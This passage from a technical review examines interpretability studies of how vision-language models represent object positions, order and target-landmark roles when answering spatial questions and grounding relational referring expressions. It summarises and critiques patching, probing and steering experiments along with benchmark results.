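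Steering, which needs no second run, adds a chosen direction to a vector inside the model, for example one that stands for "further left". The researcher then checks whether the answer shifts that way. A large enough change in any direction will disturb a model, so the result is informative only when compared with the effect of a random change of the same size.

### Location codes on object words

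Kang and colleagues began with patching. They used COCO-spatial, a set of everyday photographs with labelled spatial relations, and asked questions such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" They ran the model on each photograph and on its mirror image, then copied vectors from the mirrored run into the original run, one layer at a time. They copied either all the visual tokens, all the text tokens, or only the words that name the two objects. They measured the effect as

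belief shift = (P original − P after swap) / (P original − P mirror image)

where P is the probability of the answer that is right for the original photograph. If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.9 for the original, 0.1 for the mirror image and 0.5 after the swap, the belief shift is 0.5. A value of 1 means that the swap had the same effect as showing the model the mirror image.

Swapping the visual tokens had a strong effect in the early layers and none in the later ones. Swapping all the text had no effect in the early layers and a strong one in the later layers. Swapping only the object words changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. Position information therefore seems to move from the visual tokens to the object words in the middle layers, and from there to the rest of the text. As a control, the researchers swapped in vectors from a recoloured photograph, which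 produced only noise. That control is weak because recolouring hardly changes a left-right answer, so the formula for the effect divides by a number close to zero.

If the object words carry positions, it should be possible to isolate the part of the vector that does so. Kang and colleagues pasted pictures of 55 objects, in pairs, onto photographic backgrounds, with each object in one cell of a four-by-four grid. They made 86,400 such images and recorded the vector of each object's word. The location code for column i and row j is

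Δ(i, j) = average over objects o of [φₒ(i, j) − φ̄ₒ]

Here φₒ(i, j) is the vector of the word for object o when the object is in cell (i, j), and φ̄ₒ is the mean of that vector over all 16 cells. For the word "mug", the mean contains whatever doesn't depend on the mug's cell, such as the meaning of the word and the wording of the question, so subtracting it leaves the part that does. Averaging over many objects then removes whatever is specific to mugs.

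The researchers also computed a horizontal and a vertical direction by averaging the differences between codes for cells at different points along each axis. The 16 codes formed a rough four-by-four grid when plotted along these directions, and the model's vector for the word "left" lay nearer the codes for the leftmost cells. In some of the 11 models the two directions were strongly correlated, so those models may confuse horizontal with vertical position.

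The plain prompt "Is there an x or y in the image?" gave nearly the same codes as a spatial question. A model therefore seems to attach a position to an object's name whenever the name appears. It would also need to do this to draw a box for a direct expression.

Kang and colleagues offer a simple explanation of where the codes come from. Suppose each visual token is the sum of a part for what the patch shows and a part for where the patch is. When the model processes the word "mug", it gives most weight to the patch that shows the mug and adds a transformed copy of that patch's vector to the word. The part for what the patch shows is the same in every cell, so subtracting the mean over all cells cancels it and leaves a transformed copy of the patch's position. They tested whether a linear formula could predict the location codes from the position information that the models attach to patches.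 With three independent dimensions, the formula explained 85 to 90 percent of the variation in three models, though the researchers fitted and scored it on the same data.

They then steered the models by changing the location codes on the object words to favour the wrong answer to each COCO-spatial question. They counted a reversal whenever the more probable of the two answers changed. Across the 11 models, the median reversal rate was about 64 percent, compared with 29.5 percent for random vectors of the same length. Two choices made this large gap easier to get. The researchers scaled the added code to five times the length of the word's own vector, which is strong enough to reverse nearly a third of answers even in a random direction. They also reported the three layers where the location codes worked best, and took the random results from those same layers.

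A left-right reversal also doesn't prove that the model compares two objects. When the researchers moved only the code on the subject of the question (the dog, in the example) to the right, the model became more likely to answer "right". It would do the same if it ignored the cat and only read which side of the picture the dog was on. A test with questions about distance is more informative. Moving the subject's code to the right made "far" more likely when the other object was on the left and less likely when it was on the right. A rule based on the subject's position alone cannot produce this difference.

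Kang and colleagues also used the codes to look for the causes of errors. In two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.2 11B, the codes disagreed with the true layout more often when the answer was wrong, so the language part of the model was apparently reasoning correctly from wrong information. Putting the correct codes into LLaVA's first layer raised its accuracy on artificial images by 13.4 percent, while Llama gained about 1 percent. When the researchers trained the small model Qwen2-2B with an extra penalty for wrong location codes, it reached 91 percent on COCO-spatial, compared with 85 percent after the same training without the penalty.

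The codes represent objects' positions in the two-dimensional image. In LLaVA, steering an object's code up or down changed answers about "front" and "behind" as well as "above" and "below", so the model may use vertical position in the image to interpret a phrase like "the mug behind the laptop".

### Order codes on visual tokens

A relational referring expression gives the relation and leaves the model to find the object, unlike a question such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", which asks for the relation itself. Cui, Prakash and colleagues studied a task closer to relational referring. Each picture shows three evenly spaced squares in a row or column, and the model has to complete a sentence such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". Other versions use coloured shapes or pictures of objects. The researchers tested five models and reported mainly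 on Qwen2-VL-7B, which answered all the questions about squares correctly.

They first patched the last token, copying its vector from a second run into the first, one layer at a time. Suppose the picture in the first run shows a red, a green and a blue square from left to right, and the question asks for the square left of the green one, so the answer is red. The second run uses a picture with other colours and asks for the square on the right, which is black.

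| Layers patched | Answer | What the copied vector carried |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 19 | red | nothing that affects the answer |
| 20 to 22 | blue | the place in the row (third) |
| 23 to 27 | black | the colour itself |

Blue was not the answer to either question, and the model could only arrive at it by taking "third" from the second run and looking up the third square in the first picture. The model therefore works out which place in the row the sentence refers to before it retrieves the colour. This kind of location code, which represents an object's place in a sequence, can be called an order code. The other four models passed through the same three stages at slightly different layers.

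To find where the order code comes from, the team next trained linear probes on the visual tokens leaving the vision encoder, using 90 pictures. In 30 new pictures, the probes identified the left, middle and right squares almost perfectly. They also gave the empty background above and below each square the same label as the square, so their output formed vertical strips across the picture.

To test whether the model uses these strips, the researchers used a second picture with the red and blue squares exchanged. They replaced the tokens of the left-hand red square with those of the right-hand red square in the second picture, and did the same for the blue square. Each place in the sequence still held the same colour, but its vectors now carried the order code for the opposite side. Replacing only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer, but replacing the strips of background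 around them as well switched it from red to blue. The swap worked directly after the vision encoder and still worked at layers in the low twenties, by which point the last token had received the information needed for the answer.

An appendix to the paper suggests that background patches carry their own column position rather than information about nearby objects. In Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, the strips are there before the first layer of the vision encoder exchanges any information between patches, so a background patch cannot yet carry anything about the square next to it. It carries only its own column, which the encoder adds to every patch at the start. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which supplies positions differently, the strips form over the first five to ten layers.

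By the end of the encoder, the vectors contain both a square's place in the order and its absolute position. The team made two layouts, one shifted left and one shifted right, so that the same spot in the picture held the last square in one layout and the first in the other. A probe trained on both layouts distinguished the two cases, which it could not have done from the spot alone. A probe trained on one layout mostly failed on the other, which shows that the vectors contain absolute position too. Patching also gave a mixed result, with substantial probability on both the answer that fits the order and the answer that fits the absolute position.

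### The backup in the language model

The "dual mechanisms" of the title are the order code from the vision encoder and a weaker one that the language model can produce on its own. To isolate the second, Cui, Prakash and colleagues removed position information from the visual tokens. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour alone in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those of an empty picture. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy dropped from 100 to 60 percent on squares, 62 percent on shapes and 43 percent on objects.

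The paper compares these figures with a chance level of 33 percent and concludes that the language model partly compensates. A fairer comparison is 50 percent, because the question names the middle square and leaves only two to choose from. By that standard, 60 percent is modestly above chance and 43 percent is below it. Patching gives better evidence that the language model compensates. After the removal, swapping the tokens of the squares alone did reverse the answer in layers 11 to 20, though the test could use only pictures that the impaired model still got right. The order code that the language model builds is almost purely relative and contains little information about absolute position.

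Mistral's Pixtral-12B is an exception. Swapping strips had no effect on it until layers 8 to 17 of the language model, where the backup also appears. Pixtral seems to rely on the backup all the time. It answered only 55 percent of the questions about squares correctly.

### Strengthening the order signal

If the vision encoder supplies the order code, a stronger code might correct errors on real photographs. The researchers multiplied the directions their probes had learned by a strength between 1 and 15 and added them to every visual token. They tested this on COCO-spatial and counted an item as correct only if the model gave the right answer with the two options in both orders.

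| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 53% | 60% |
| Failures corrected, best strength for each item | 40.2% | 54.5% |
| Same, random directions | 9.6% | 13.1% |
| Failures corrected, one strength for all items | 26.8% | 42.6% |
| Same, random directions | 7.7% | 13.1% |
| Accuracy on all items at strength 6 | 53.6% | 70.9% |

The headline figures, 40 and 54 percent of failures corrected, come from choosing the best strength for each item, which requires knowing the right answer. The paper calls this an upper bound. When the researchers chose the strength on one set of failures and tested it on another, the order directions corrected 22 to 38 percent, and random directions corrected 0 to 19 percent. The last row of the table matters most for using the method. At strength 6, Gemma's new errors nearly cancelled its corrections, while Qwen2-VL-2B gained 11 points.

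The intervention is also harder to interpret than its name suggests. The researchers add the same vector to every visual token, which does not change the difference between a token on the left and one on the right, so the intervention cannot work by moving two objects' codes further apart. Perhaps it makes the language model give more weight to position information in general. That would explain why directions learned from left and right corrected 33.3 percent of the failures on above and below, almost as many as directions learned from above and below themselves (35.2 percent). Cui, Prakash and colleagues attribute the transfer to a shared code for "first" and "second" on both axes, which is also possible. The experiment gives clearer evidence that the probe directions affect the model's answers than of how they do so.

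### Object words or visual tokens

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kang and colleagues' own experiment showed that the visual tokens determine the answer in the early layers, and they explain the codes on words as coming from the positions of patches. So the visual tokens come first, and the object words get the codes from them in the middle layers. Whether the words are a necessary stage is still disputed.

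Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, argue that whether a model answers from its text tokens or its image tokens depends on the question. They replaced the vectors of all the text tokens with those from a run on a different picture, so that the text and image tokens pointed to different answers. When asked about the relation between two objects, Qwen3-VL-4B followed the text tokens on 98 percent of artificial images and 91 percent of photographs. When asked what an object is, it followed the image tokens on 100 and 97 percent. They suggest that Kang and colleagues found codes on words because their questions were about relations, while Cui, Prakash and colleagues asked for a colour, which in effect tested recognition.

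That explanation is plausible, though Salazar and colleagues did not run the colour task. Another reason may be that a location code can be attached only to a word in the prompt, and in "the square to the left of the green square" no word names the target's colour. Two results fit this idea. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in a recognition question, the model began to use the text tokens. Kang and colleagues found that colour words can also carry positions. They compared pictures in which two objects stayed in place but exchanged colours, and swapping the vectors of the colour words in the middle layers changed the answer. In the example they show in detail, swapping the vector of the object's name had no effect. A model could match "red" to "mug" by checking whether both have the same position, in which case even a direct expression would depend on location codes.

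The order of the prompt also limits what the visual tokens can encode. A token in a language model can take in information only from earlier tokens, and the image usually comes before the question. The visual tokens can then hold every mug's position, but they cannot mark one mug as the target, because the model computes them without access to the phrase. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that when the text came first, a probe on an object's visual tokens could predict whether the task referred to that object, most accurately in the middle to late layers. Without the task text, the probe did no better than chance. So with the usual order, the model has to combine position and phrase later, in the text tokens or the last token.

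Salazar and colleagues found by patching that Qwen3-VL-4B carries an object's identity directly from the visual tokens to the last token. But when they blocked that route, accuracy did not fall, because the model used the text instead. Experiments that remove a model's usual source of information therefore show what the model can do without it, which may differ from what it normally does. The same caution applies to the language model's backup order code, which appears clearly only after researchers remove the main one.

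A location code can also be present without affecting the model's answer. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, built location codes for ten models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, using objects from the RefCOCO datasets and questions about which quarter of the picture each was in. Steering the object word had almost no effect in the first eight layers, although the codes were already present. It worked only from the middle layers on, where it moved 9 percent more answers to the chosen quarter than a random push did in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 33 percent more in DeepSeek's Janus-Pro-7B.

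The effect also depended on the prompt. When Wang and Xu added "Let's think step by step", steering the object word almost stopped affecting the model's immediate choice of answer in eight of the ten models. When they asked the model to describe where it saw the object, the effect came back in all ten. The weaker effect with step-by-step prompting need not conflict with Dong and colleagues' finding that reasoning in text improves scores on Ref-Adv, because Wang and Xu measured the model's preference before it had written any reasoning. In three models they measured again just before the answer letter, and steering raised the score of the chosen quarter. The position information evidently reaches the answer later when the model reasons first.

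### Where left and right come from

Patching whole strips moves everything that the visual tokens contain, not only positions. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed positions alone. A vision-language model could get left and right from three sources. First, the content of a patch may show a direction, as a car's headlights do. Second, the vision encoder attaches a column and row number to each patch. Third, the language model receives the visual tokens in a fixed order and gives them its own positions. Mirroring a photograph changes all three at once.

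The team renumbered the encoder's columns from right to left without moving any pixels, so that in a picture W patches wide, column w became column W − 1 − w. They then asked the model the 383 left-right questions in CV-Bench, a multiple-choice benchmark about photographs, and compared its answers with those it gave when the photographs themselves were mirrored.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3-2B |
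|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer matches the answer for the mirrored photograph | 8.6% | 6.3% | 19.8% |
| Match after renumbering the encoder's columns | 93.2% | 89.6% | 84.3% |
| Answers changed by mirroring the language model's positions | 0.3% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

(The last row covers only questions that the model got right for both the original and the mirrored photograph.)

Changing the encoder's column numbers alone made the models answer as though the picture were flipped. Mirroring the positions in the language model or reversing the order of the visual tokens had almost no effect. The test of the language model's positions is weak for Qwen2.5-VL, because the width numbers barely affect its calculations. In InternVL3 the width numbers have a large effect on the calculations, yet the answers still stayed the same. So in these models left and right originate in the vision encoder, which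 Cui, Prakash and colleagues also identify as the main source. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the encoder's last layer accounts for about three quarters of the effect.

The two studies differ on the backup. When Cui, Yang and colleagues removed the column information from the encoder, accuracy on left-right questions fell to chance, between 48 and 50 percent. They found a small contribution from the language model only in the few items that the models still got right for both photographs.

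The high match rates overstate how exactly the answers follow the positions, because with two options, any disturbance that changes an answer produces the answer for the mirrored photograph. The team therefore also shuffled the columns at random and sorted the results by whether the shuffle reversed the order of the two objects. Across four models, shuffles that reversed the order changed answers 19 to 31 percentage points more often than those that preserved it. But shuffles that preserved the order still changed 17 to 44 percent of answers, so part of the effect comes from the disruption itself.

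Another control casts more serious doubt on this view. The researchers shifted the columns by half the width of the picture, swapping its left and right halves. If both objects are in the same half, they move together and keep their order, so a model that compared their positions should give the same answer as before. InternVL3-2B changed its answer in 96.8 percent of these cases, but in only 82.6 percent of cases where the shift reversed the order. It seems to check which half of the picture the subject is in and ignore the second object. The three Qwen models fit the comparison view better, changing their answers 27 to 50 percentage points more often when the shift reversed the order. Cui, Yang and colleagues state that their analysis does not separate the order of the objects from the half where the subject lands.

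### From position codes to finding the mug

The same doubt applies to the order code of Cui, Prakash and colleagues, because the landmark is the middle object in all their pictures. "To the left of the green square" always means the first square in the row, and "to the right" always means the third. A model can therefore get every item right by treating "left" as "first" and "right" as "third", without using the green square's position.

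The experiment cannot show whether the model uses an order code or a shortcut that turns "right" into "last", because both rules always give the same answer in a row of three with the landmark in the middle. They can give different answers in the earlier example of the three mugs and the laptop. With the laptop at 350, the order from left to right is mug, laptop, mug, mug. A model with an order code could find the first mug to the right of the laptop by going one place past the laptop, to the third object, while the rightmost-mug shortcut would pick the fourth. With the laptop at 650, the order is mug, mug, laptop, mug, and both rules pick the fourth object. In the experiment, the patched vector in layers 20 to 22 might even carry only the direction word, since that alone determines the place. The same team's test on diagonal arrangements has the same problem. Moving the landmark to the end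 of a longer row would separate the rules.

Several mugs in one picture are also a problem for the idea that words carry position codes. Kang and colleagues' explanation assumes that the object appears in one place, so the word "mug" can take its position from one patch. With three mugs, the word might take on the average of their positions, or the position of the most conspicuous one, which would be a form of the shortcut view. Or the model might select one mug later, at the end of the phrase. None of the steering experiments tested this.

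*Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) extends the codes to three objects. In LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral-12B, the codes for left, middle and right lay in that order along one axis, and they could identify the positions of objects in new examples. The codes appeared both at the source objects and where the question mentioned an object. They give a model the positions it needs for a comparison, but it may still mix up which object is the target and which is the landmark.

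Most of these experiments test a one-word answer, such as "left" or "red", whereas grounding requires a box. Cui, Yang and colleagues ran a small test with boxes, using RefCOCO expressions that contain "left" or "right" and pictures with another object of the same category on the other side. When they renumbered the encoder's columns as before, Qwen2.5-VL-7B drew the box that it draws for the mirrored photograph in 57.3 percent of 131 items, compared with 3.8 percent without the change. The encoder's position information therefore affects which object the model selects, not only which word it outputs. But about a third of the boxes matched none of the expected outcomes, and renumbering the columns also impaired the models' ability to count and to read printed words. The test is also limited to phrases like "giraffe on left", which need no landmark, so a model can handle them with absolute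 position alone.

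## The view that positions are encoded but roles are confused

To interpret "the mug to the right of the laptop", a model has to keep track of the objects' roles (which is the target and which is the landmark) as well as their positions. "The laptop to the right of the mug" involves the same two positions but describes the opposite arrangement. *Asymmetric Coding of Categorical Spatial Relations in Both Language and Vision* (Roth and Franconeri, 2012) reports evidence that people may distinguish these roles in perception as well as in language.

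A third view, between the two already described, is that models encode positions well enough but do not reliably distinguish the roles. *Who Is Left of Whom?*, by Song, Paperno and Gatt of Utrecht University, makes the fullest case for it. An earlier benchmark for image-text models, *VALSE* (2021), included 949 items in which the participants in an action swap roles. Song and colleagues added matched pairs of questions about position and looked inside the models for a signal that marks the roles.

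### Exchanging places and exchanging roles

Song and colleagues asked questions such as "Is the blue square to the left or right of the green triangle?" and altered each item in two ways. In a location swap, the square and the triangle exchange places and the question stays the same. In a role reversal, the picture stays the same and the question asks where the triangle is relative to the square. Each change reverses the right answer, and a model passes a pair only if it answers both versions correctly.

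They tested ten vision-language models on drawings of two or three coloured shapes and on What'sUp, a set of staged photographs that show the same objects in different arrangements. They also gave written descriptions of the scenes to the vision-language models and to the language models these were built from.

The table shows results for four of the models on the photographs. The shares of role pairs with one or no correct answer can be calculated from the published scores, because every question counted in the accuracy score belongs to exactly one role pair.

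| | Single questions correct | Role pairs: both correct | Role pairs: one correct | Role pairs: neither correct | Location pairs: both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 88.85% | 81.03% | 15.6% | 3.3% | 78.31% |
| Pixtral-12B | 84.49% | 72.88% | 23.2% | 3.9% | 70.33% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.31% | 89.17% | 10.3% | 0.6% | 88.49% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 96.32% | 94.30% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 92.23% |

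A drop in accuracy from single questions to pairs does not by itself show that a model confuses roles. If LLaVA-1.6-Mistral's errors on the two questions were independent, it would get both right in about 79 percent of pairs (0.8885 squared), which is close to its actual pair scores.

Paired scores are most useful for exposing a model that always gives the same answer. Vicuna, the language model inside several LLaVA models, scored 50 percent on single questions when it read text descriptions of the drawn scenes. It scored zero on both kinds of pair because it nearly always answered "left" or "above". Random guessing would have passed a quarter of the pairs. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which combines Vicuna with a vision encoder, passed 85.9 percent of role pairs when it saw the drawings.

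### Ignoring roles and reversing them

How often a model gets one question in a pair right, rather than neither, helps to identify its error. A model that mistook the landmark for the target in both questions would get both wrong, while a model that ignored the roles would give the same answer twice and get one right. Guessing would produce two pairs with one correct answer for every pair with none.

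For every pair with no correct answers, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral had almost five with one correct answer, and Qwen3-VL-8B had nearly twenty. When these models failed a pair, they therefore usually answered as though it didn't matter which object the question was about. Qwen3-VL-4B made the same error when given text descriptions of the What'sUp scenes. It answered 70.4 percent of single questions correctly, but it got both questions right in only 42.8 percent of role pairs and both wrong in only 2 percent. Errors in visual perception cannot explain those failures, since the text described the layout.

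Cui, Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in three other models on CV-Bench. When they swapped the two objects in questions a model had answered wrongly, the answer stayed the same in 64 to 93 percent of cases. They point out that this could have other causes. A model may fail to find the objects and fall back on a preferred word, or it may ignore the landmark, as InternVL3-2B seemed to do in their column-shift test, and say "left" for both objects whenever both are in the left half. The preferred-word explanation fits Qwen2.5-VL-3B especially well. On left-right questions, 93.2 percent of its wrong answers matched the answer it gave to a blank image, compared with 62.5 percent of its correct ones.

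Some models do reverse roles. *ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) tested whether models can tell who does what to whom, using 192 generated images of a person in red and a person in blue. Models judged whether a sentence matched the picture, and half of the sentence types named the person acted upon first. On such sentences in German, MiniCPM-V-4.5 was right 6.8 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-32B 18.8 percent. Scores so far below chance (50 percent) suggest that both models took the first person mentioned to be the one acting. Both also struggled with the German sentences alone, so the errors came at least partly from misunderstanding the text.

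Qwen3-VL-8B fits the middle view better. It identified the person acting in 99.0 percent of the images and in every Turkish sentence that named the other person first. But when judging whether an image and a sentence agreed, it was right only 65.1 percent of the time. Comparing its two separate answers outside the model would have given about 99 percent accuracy. Prompts that told models to identify both people before answering did not reliably help. Abtahi and Maksud acknowledge that a tendency to answer "yes" may explain part of the gap. The problem also shrinks with model size, and Qwen3-VL-32B was nearly perfect.

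### From the image tokens to the last token

Song and colleagues used activation patching on LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B to find where the models combine positions with roles. For each model, they kept only the pairs it answered correctly.

For location swaps, the information that determined the answer followed the route Kang and colleagues had found. It moved from the image tokens to the two object names in the middle layers and reached the last token in the late layers. Changing the image tokens also changed the position signal later carried by the object names. Averaged over layers, swapping all the image tokens reversed 51 to 69 percent of answers. Swapping only the tokens of the two objects and of the rows or columns through them reversed 5 to 34 percent.

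The team also directly swapped the location codes on the two object names, which reversed 75 to 94 percent of answers at the most effective layer. The codes therefore affect the answer, but the same two codes have to lead to "left" for one question and "right" when the objects' roles are reversed, so something else in the model must mark the roles.

If the picture comes before the question, the image tokens are identical in both runs of a role reversal, so they can't carry that signal. As expected, copying them had no effect, while copying the object names and, later, the last token restored the answer. But this does not separate an object's role from its name, since the two questions also put the names in different places.

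Salazar and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B's answers about relations follow the text tokens, which is further evidence that the comparison takes place among the words of the question. When they prevented the question's tokens from reading the image tokens, accuracy on relations in photographs fell by 34.9 points, compared with 1.5 points when they did the same to the last token. In another test, they replaced the picture with random noise and inserted the question's vectors from a run with the real photograph. The model still answered 94.9 percent of the relation questions correctly, so those vectors contained nearly everything it needed.

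Their results on locating a single named object are closer to grounding. The model had to classify the object's position in the picture as top, bottom, left or right. With one shape on a plain background, its answers followed the image tokens every time, but with photographs they followed the text tokens in 89.9 percent of cases. Salazar and colleagues suggest that photographs often contain distractors, so the model may first have to identify the object in question. If so, the words of the phrase would matter even for a direct expression in a cluttered scene.

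The route differs between models. Wang and Xu changed location codes at the object word and at the last token of the prompt. In InternVL3-8B, the effect at the object word peaked in layer 12 (11 percentage points more than a random change), and the effect at the last token peaked in layer 20 (46 points). In Janus-Pro-7B, the effect stayed at the object word, and in the Gemma-3 models, changes at the last token had only a weak effect.

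### The role direction

To isolate the role from the name, Song and colleagues compared the same object in both roles:

role direction = average over objects of [vector of the object's name as target − vector of the same name as landmark]

In "Is the blue square to the left or right of the green triangle?", the target comes first, so this difference would reflect both the object's role and its place in the sentence. The researchers therefore also used "Relative to the green triangle, is the blue square on the left or right?" and averaged the two differences. Averaging cancels the effect of order if order and role contribute separately to the vector. The differences for objects left out of the average still pointed in nearly the same direction, in all three models and with both pictures and text.

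They disrupted the signal by subtracting the role direction from the target's name and adding it to the landmark's, one layer at a time. At full strength, this moves each name by the average difference between the two roles. It reduced the models' preference for the correct answer over the reversed one more than random changes of the same size did, mainly in the early to middle layers, and stronger changes had larger effects. This is good evidence that the direction matters to the answer, but the change in preference does not show how often the answer reversed.

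Steering does the opposite, adding the direction to the target's name and subtracting it from the landmark's. Song and colleagues estimated the direction on drawn shapes, chose the layer and strength on other drawn shapes, and applied the same settings to photographs. The table gives the share of role pairs that each model passed before and after steering.

| | What'sUp, subset A | COCO-Spatial | GQA-Spatial (left and right only) |
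|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 70.6% → 73.9% | 87.7% → 91.1% | 90.9% → 93.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 96.1% → 96.6% | 93.9% → 94.8% | 97.7% → 97.7% |
| Pixtral-12B | 69.1% → 72.3% | 81.4% → 83.6% | 92.8% → 93.9% |

(The What'sUp scores differ from those in the earlier table because they cover only one subset and include both wordings of the question.)

A direction learned from coloured shapes also helps with photographs of furniture and animals, but the gains are small. On What'sUp, steering removed about a tenth of LLaVA's and Pixtral's failures. Its best result was on GQA-Spatial, where it removed a third of LLaVA's failures, though there were few of them. If a weak role signal caused most of the errors, strengthening it should have corrected more of them, unless adding one fixed vector is too crude a method. The comparisons are also only with the unsteered model, so they do not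 show how many failures a random change would have removed.

Steering helped more when the language model inside InternVL3.5 read the scene as text. Its score on role pairs from GQA-Spatial rose from 48.3 to 66.1 percent. Role confusion therefore seems to be a bigger problem with written layouts than with pictures.

### Perfect scores on drawn scenes

Five of the ten models (Pixtral-12B, both Qwen3-VL models and both InternVL3.5 models) answered every question about the drawn scenes correctly and passed every pair of both kinds. This is strong evidence against the extreme form of the shortcut view, in which models only match words to objects.

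The result also fills a gap in the evidence for the position view, because the landmark in Cui, Prakash and colleagues' pictures was always in the middle. Song and colleagues asked about every ordered pair in a row or column of three shapes. The middle shape is right of one neighbour and left of the other, so a model must use the landmark to answer every question correctly. A model that used only the target's own position would get about five in six right.

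But the perfect scores are also hard to reconcile with the middle view. Pixtral handled the roles without error in the drawings, then failed 27 percent of role pairs on What'sUp, with questions of the same form. If it can tell the target from the landmark in one kind of picture, a general inability to track roles cannot explain its failures in the other. Photographs may make the objects harder to find or their positions less clear, and the model may then fall back on a preferred answer. The role signal could also be weak and enough only when the positions are clear, which would explain why steering helps a bit.

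For some relations, models encode the positions themselves wrongly. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, compared internal vectors for inputs that differed only in the relation between two objects. "Left" and "right" formed stable, opposite directions, but the models often confused height in the picture with distance from the camera. A model that makes this mistake can get "the mug behind the laptop" wrong even if it assigns the roles correctly. Confusion about depth doesn't explain Pixtral's failures on What'sUp, though, because Pixtral failed 31 percent of role pairs in subset A, where the questions were only about left, right, above and below.

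### Naming a relation and finding an object

In the paired tests a model must name the relation, whereas in grounding it must find the object, often among several candidates. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, show that a model can lose most of its ability to locate an object and still name the relation. They replaced the visual tokens covering the target in What'sUp photographs with an average vector. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's success at drawing a box around the target fell from 84.5 to 19.6 percent (averaged over three overlap thresholds), but its accuracy at naming the relation fell only from 96.1 to 94.8 percent.

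The tokens around the target may have kept enough information about its position for a model to answer. In a photograph of two objects, a model might also infer the answer from the landmark alone, because if one object is on the right, the other is probably on the left. Either way, a model can name the relation without locating the target precisely, so a high score on role pairs doesn't show that it would put the box on the correct mug.

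In grounding, the most obvious sign of role confusion would be a box around the laptop instead of the mug. This happens in examples from *CoT Referring* (2025), where a model finds most of the landmarks and then returns an object similar to one of them. Such errors seem to be a minority, judging by *InstanceBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested mask-producing models on photographs containing at least four objects of the target's category.

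For relational expressions, 73 to 81 percent of the failures of five leading models were masks on the wrong object or on no identifiable object. In 53 to 58 percent of all failures, the model masked another object of the target's category. The other wrong or unidentifiable masks, 15 to 28 percent of all failures, would include any on a landmark of a different category. Some of the same-category masks may also be on landmarks, because a landmark can share the target's category, as in "the person between two seated women".

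Role confusion could also lead a model to the wrong mug. In the earlier example, with the laptop at 350 and mugs at 200, 500 and 800, a model that reversed the roles in "the first mug to the right of the laptop" would choose the mug at 200, which has the laptop on its right. A model that ignored the laptop and took the rightmost mug would choose the one at 800. Li and colleagues count both as the same kind of error, a switch to another object of the target's category. To tell them apart, a test would have to record which side of the landmark the chosen object is on.

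## Finding the same target by either description

A model that draws a box around the correct mug for "the mug with the chipped rim" should draw the same box for "the mug to the right of the laptop" when both phrases identify the same mug in the same picture. How often models do this is the most direct measure of whether relational expressions are harder for them than direct ones. Most benchmarks cannot be used to measure this because they describe one set of objects directly and a different set by relation.

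### Different expressions, different objects

In *RefBench-PRO*, Qwen3-VL-8B found 76.6 percent of the targets described by attributes and 68.9 percent of those described by relations. But the relational expressions are longer, averaging 14.4 words compared with 9.3, and their targets are smaller, covering an average of 6.2 percent of the image compared with 10.8 percent. Small objects are harder to box accurately, so the 7.7-point gap might have little to do with relations.

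A third group of items makes that more likely. The "position" items also describe where objects are relative to one another, but their phrases (11.0 words) and targets (8.3 percent of the image) are closer to those of the attribute items. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.1 percent on them, almost the same as on attributes, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did slightly better on position (63.0 percent) than on attributes (61.7 percent).

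The fullest comparison of this kind is *Referring Expressions as a Lens into Spatial Language Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Tumu, Shinde and Kordjamshidi, 2025). The researchers used CopsRef, a set of photographs with long expressions such as "the white napkin that is wrapped around the hot dog", and sorted its 12,586 test expressions by the number and type of spatial relations. They tested five models. MGA-Net was built for this task and computes a graph of objects and relations, Grounding DINO is a detector that takes text, and the other three are general vision-language models. They also ran OWL-ViT, another detector, giving it only the target's noun ("napkin").

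| Relations in the expression | Expressions | OWL-ViT, noun only | MGA-Net | Grounding DINO | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | DeepSeek-VL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,202 | 67.8% | 62.4% | 73.9% | 66.1% | 42.9% | 41.1% |
| One | 3,787 | 60.5% | 64.9% | 73.9% | 71.4% | 40.3% | 42.5% |
| Two | 7,417 | 52.4% | 62.0% | 69.0% | 65.0% | 31.1% | 23.5% |
| Three | 180 | 55.0% | 65.2% | 67.8% | 62.8% | 30.2% | 11.1% |
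| All | 12,586 | 56.3% | 62.9% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 35.0% | 30.1% |

The noun alone was enough to find the target in 56.34 percent of the items, more than LLaVA or DeepSeek-VL2 got right with the whole expression. This is less surprising because in 7,856 of the 12,586 items, an automatic count found at most one instance of each object the expression mentions, so a listener who knew the noun didn't need the rest.

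Relations sometimes raised accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL scored 5.3 points higher on expressions with one relation than on those with none, and MGA-Net scored 2.5 points higher. Tumu and colleagues conclude that spatial relations often help models, but that several relations at once make the task harder for vision-language models.

The noun-only detector's results complicate the second conclusion. The detector isn't given the relations, yet its accuracy falls from 67.8 to 60.5 to 52.4 percent as the number of relations rises from zero to two, so the pictures with more relations must be harder. Qwen2.5-VL is 1.7 points behind the detector with no relations, 10.9 points ahead with one and 12.6 points ahead with two. Grounding DINO's lead also grows, from 6.1 to 13.4 to 16.6 points. Harder pictures could therefore account for most of the drop in these two models, but not for the drop in DeepSeek-VL2,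 which goes from 18 points behind the detector with one relation to 44 behind with three.

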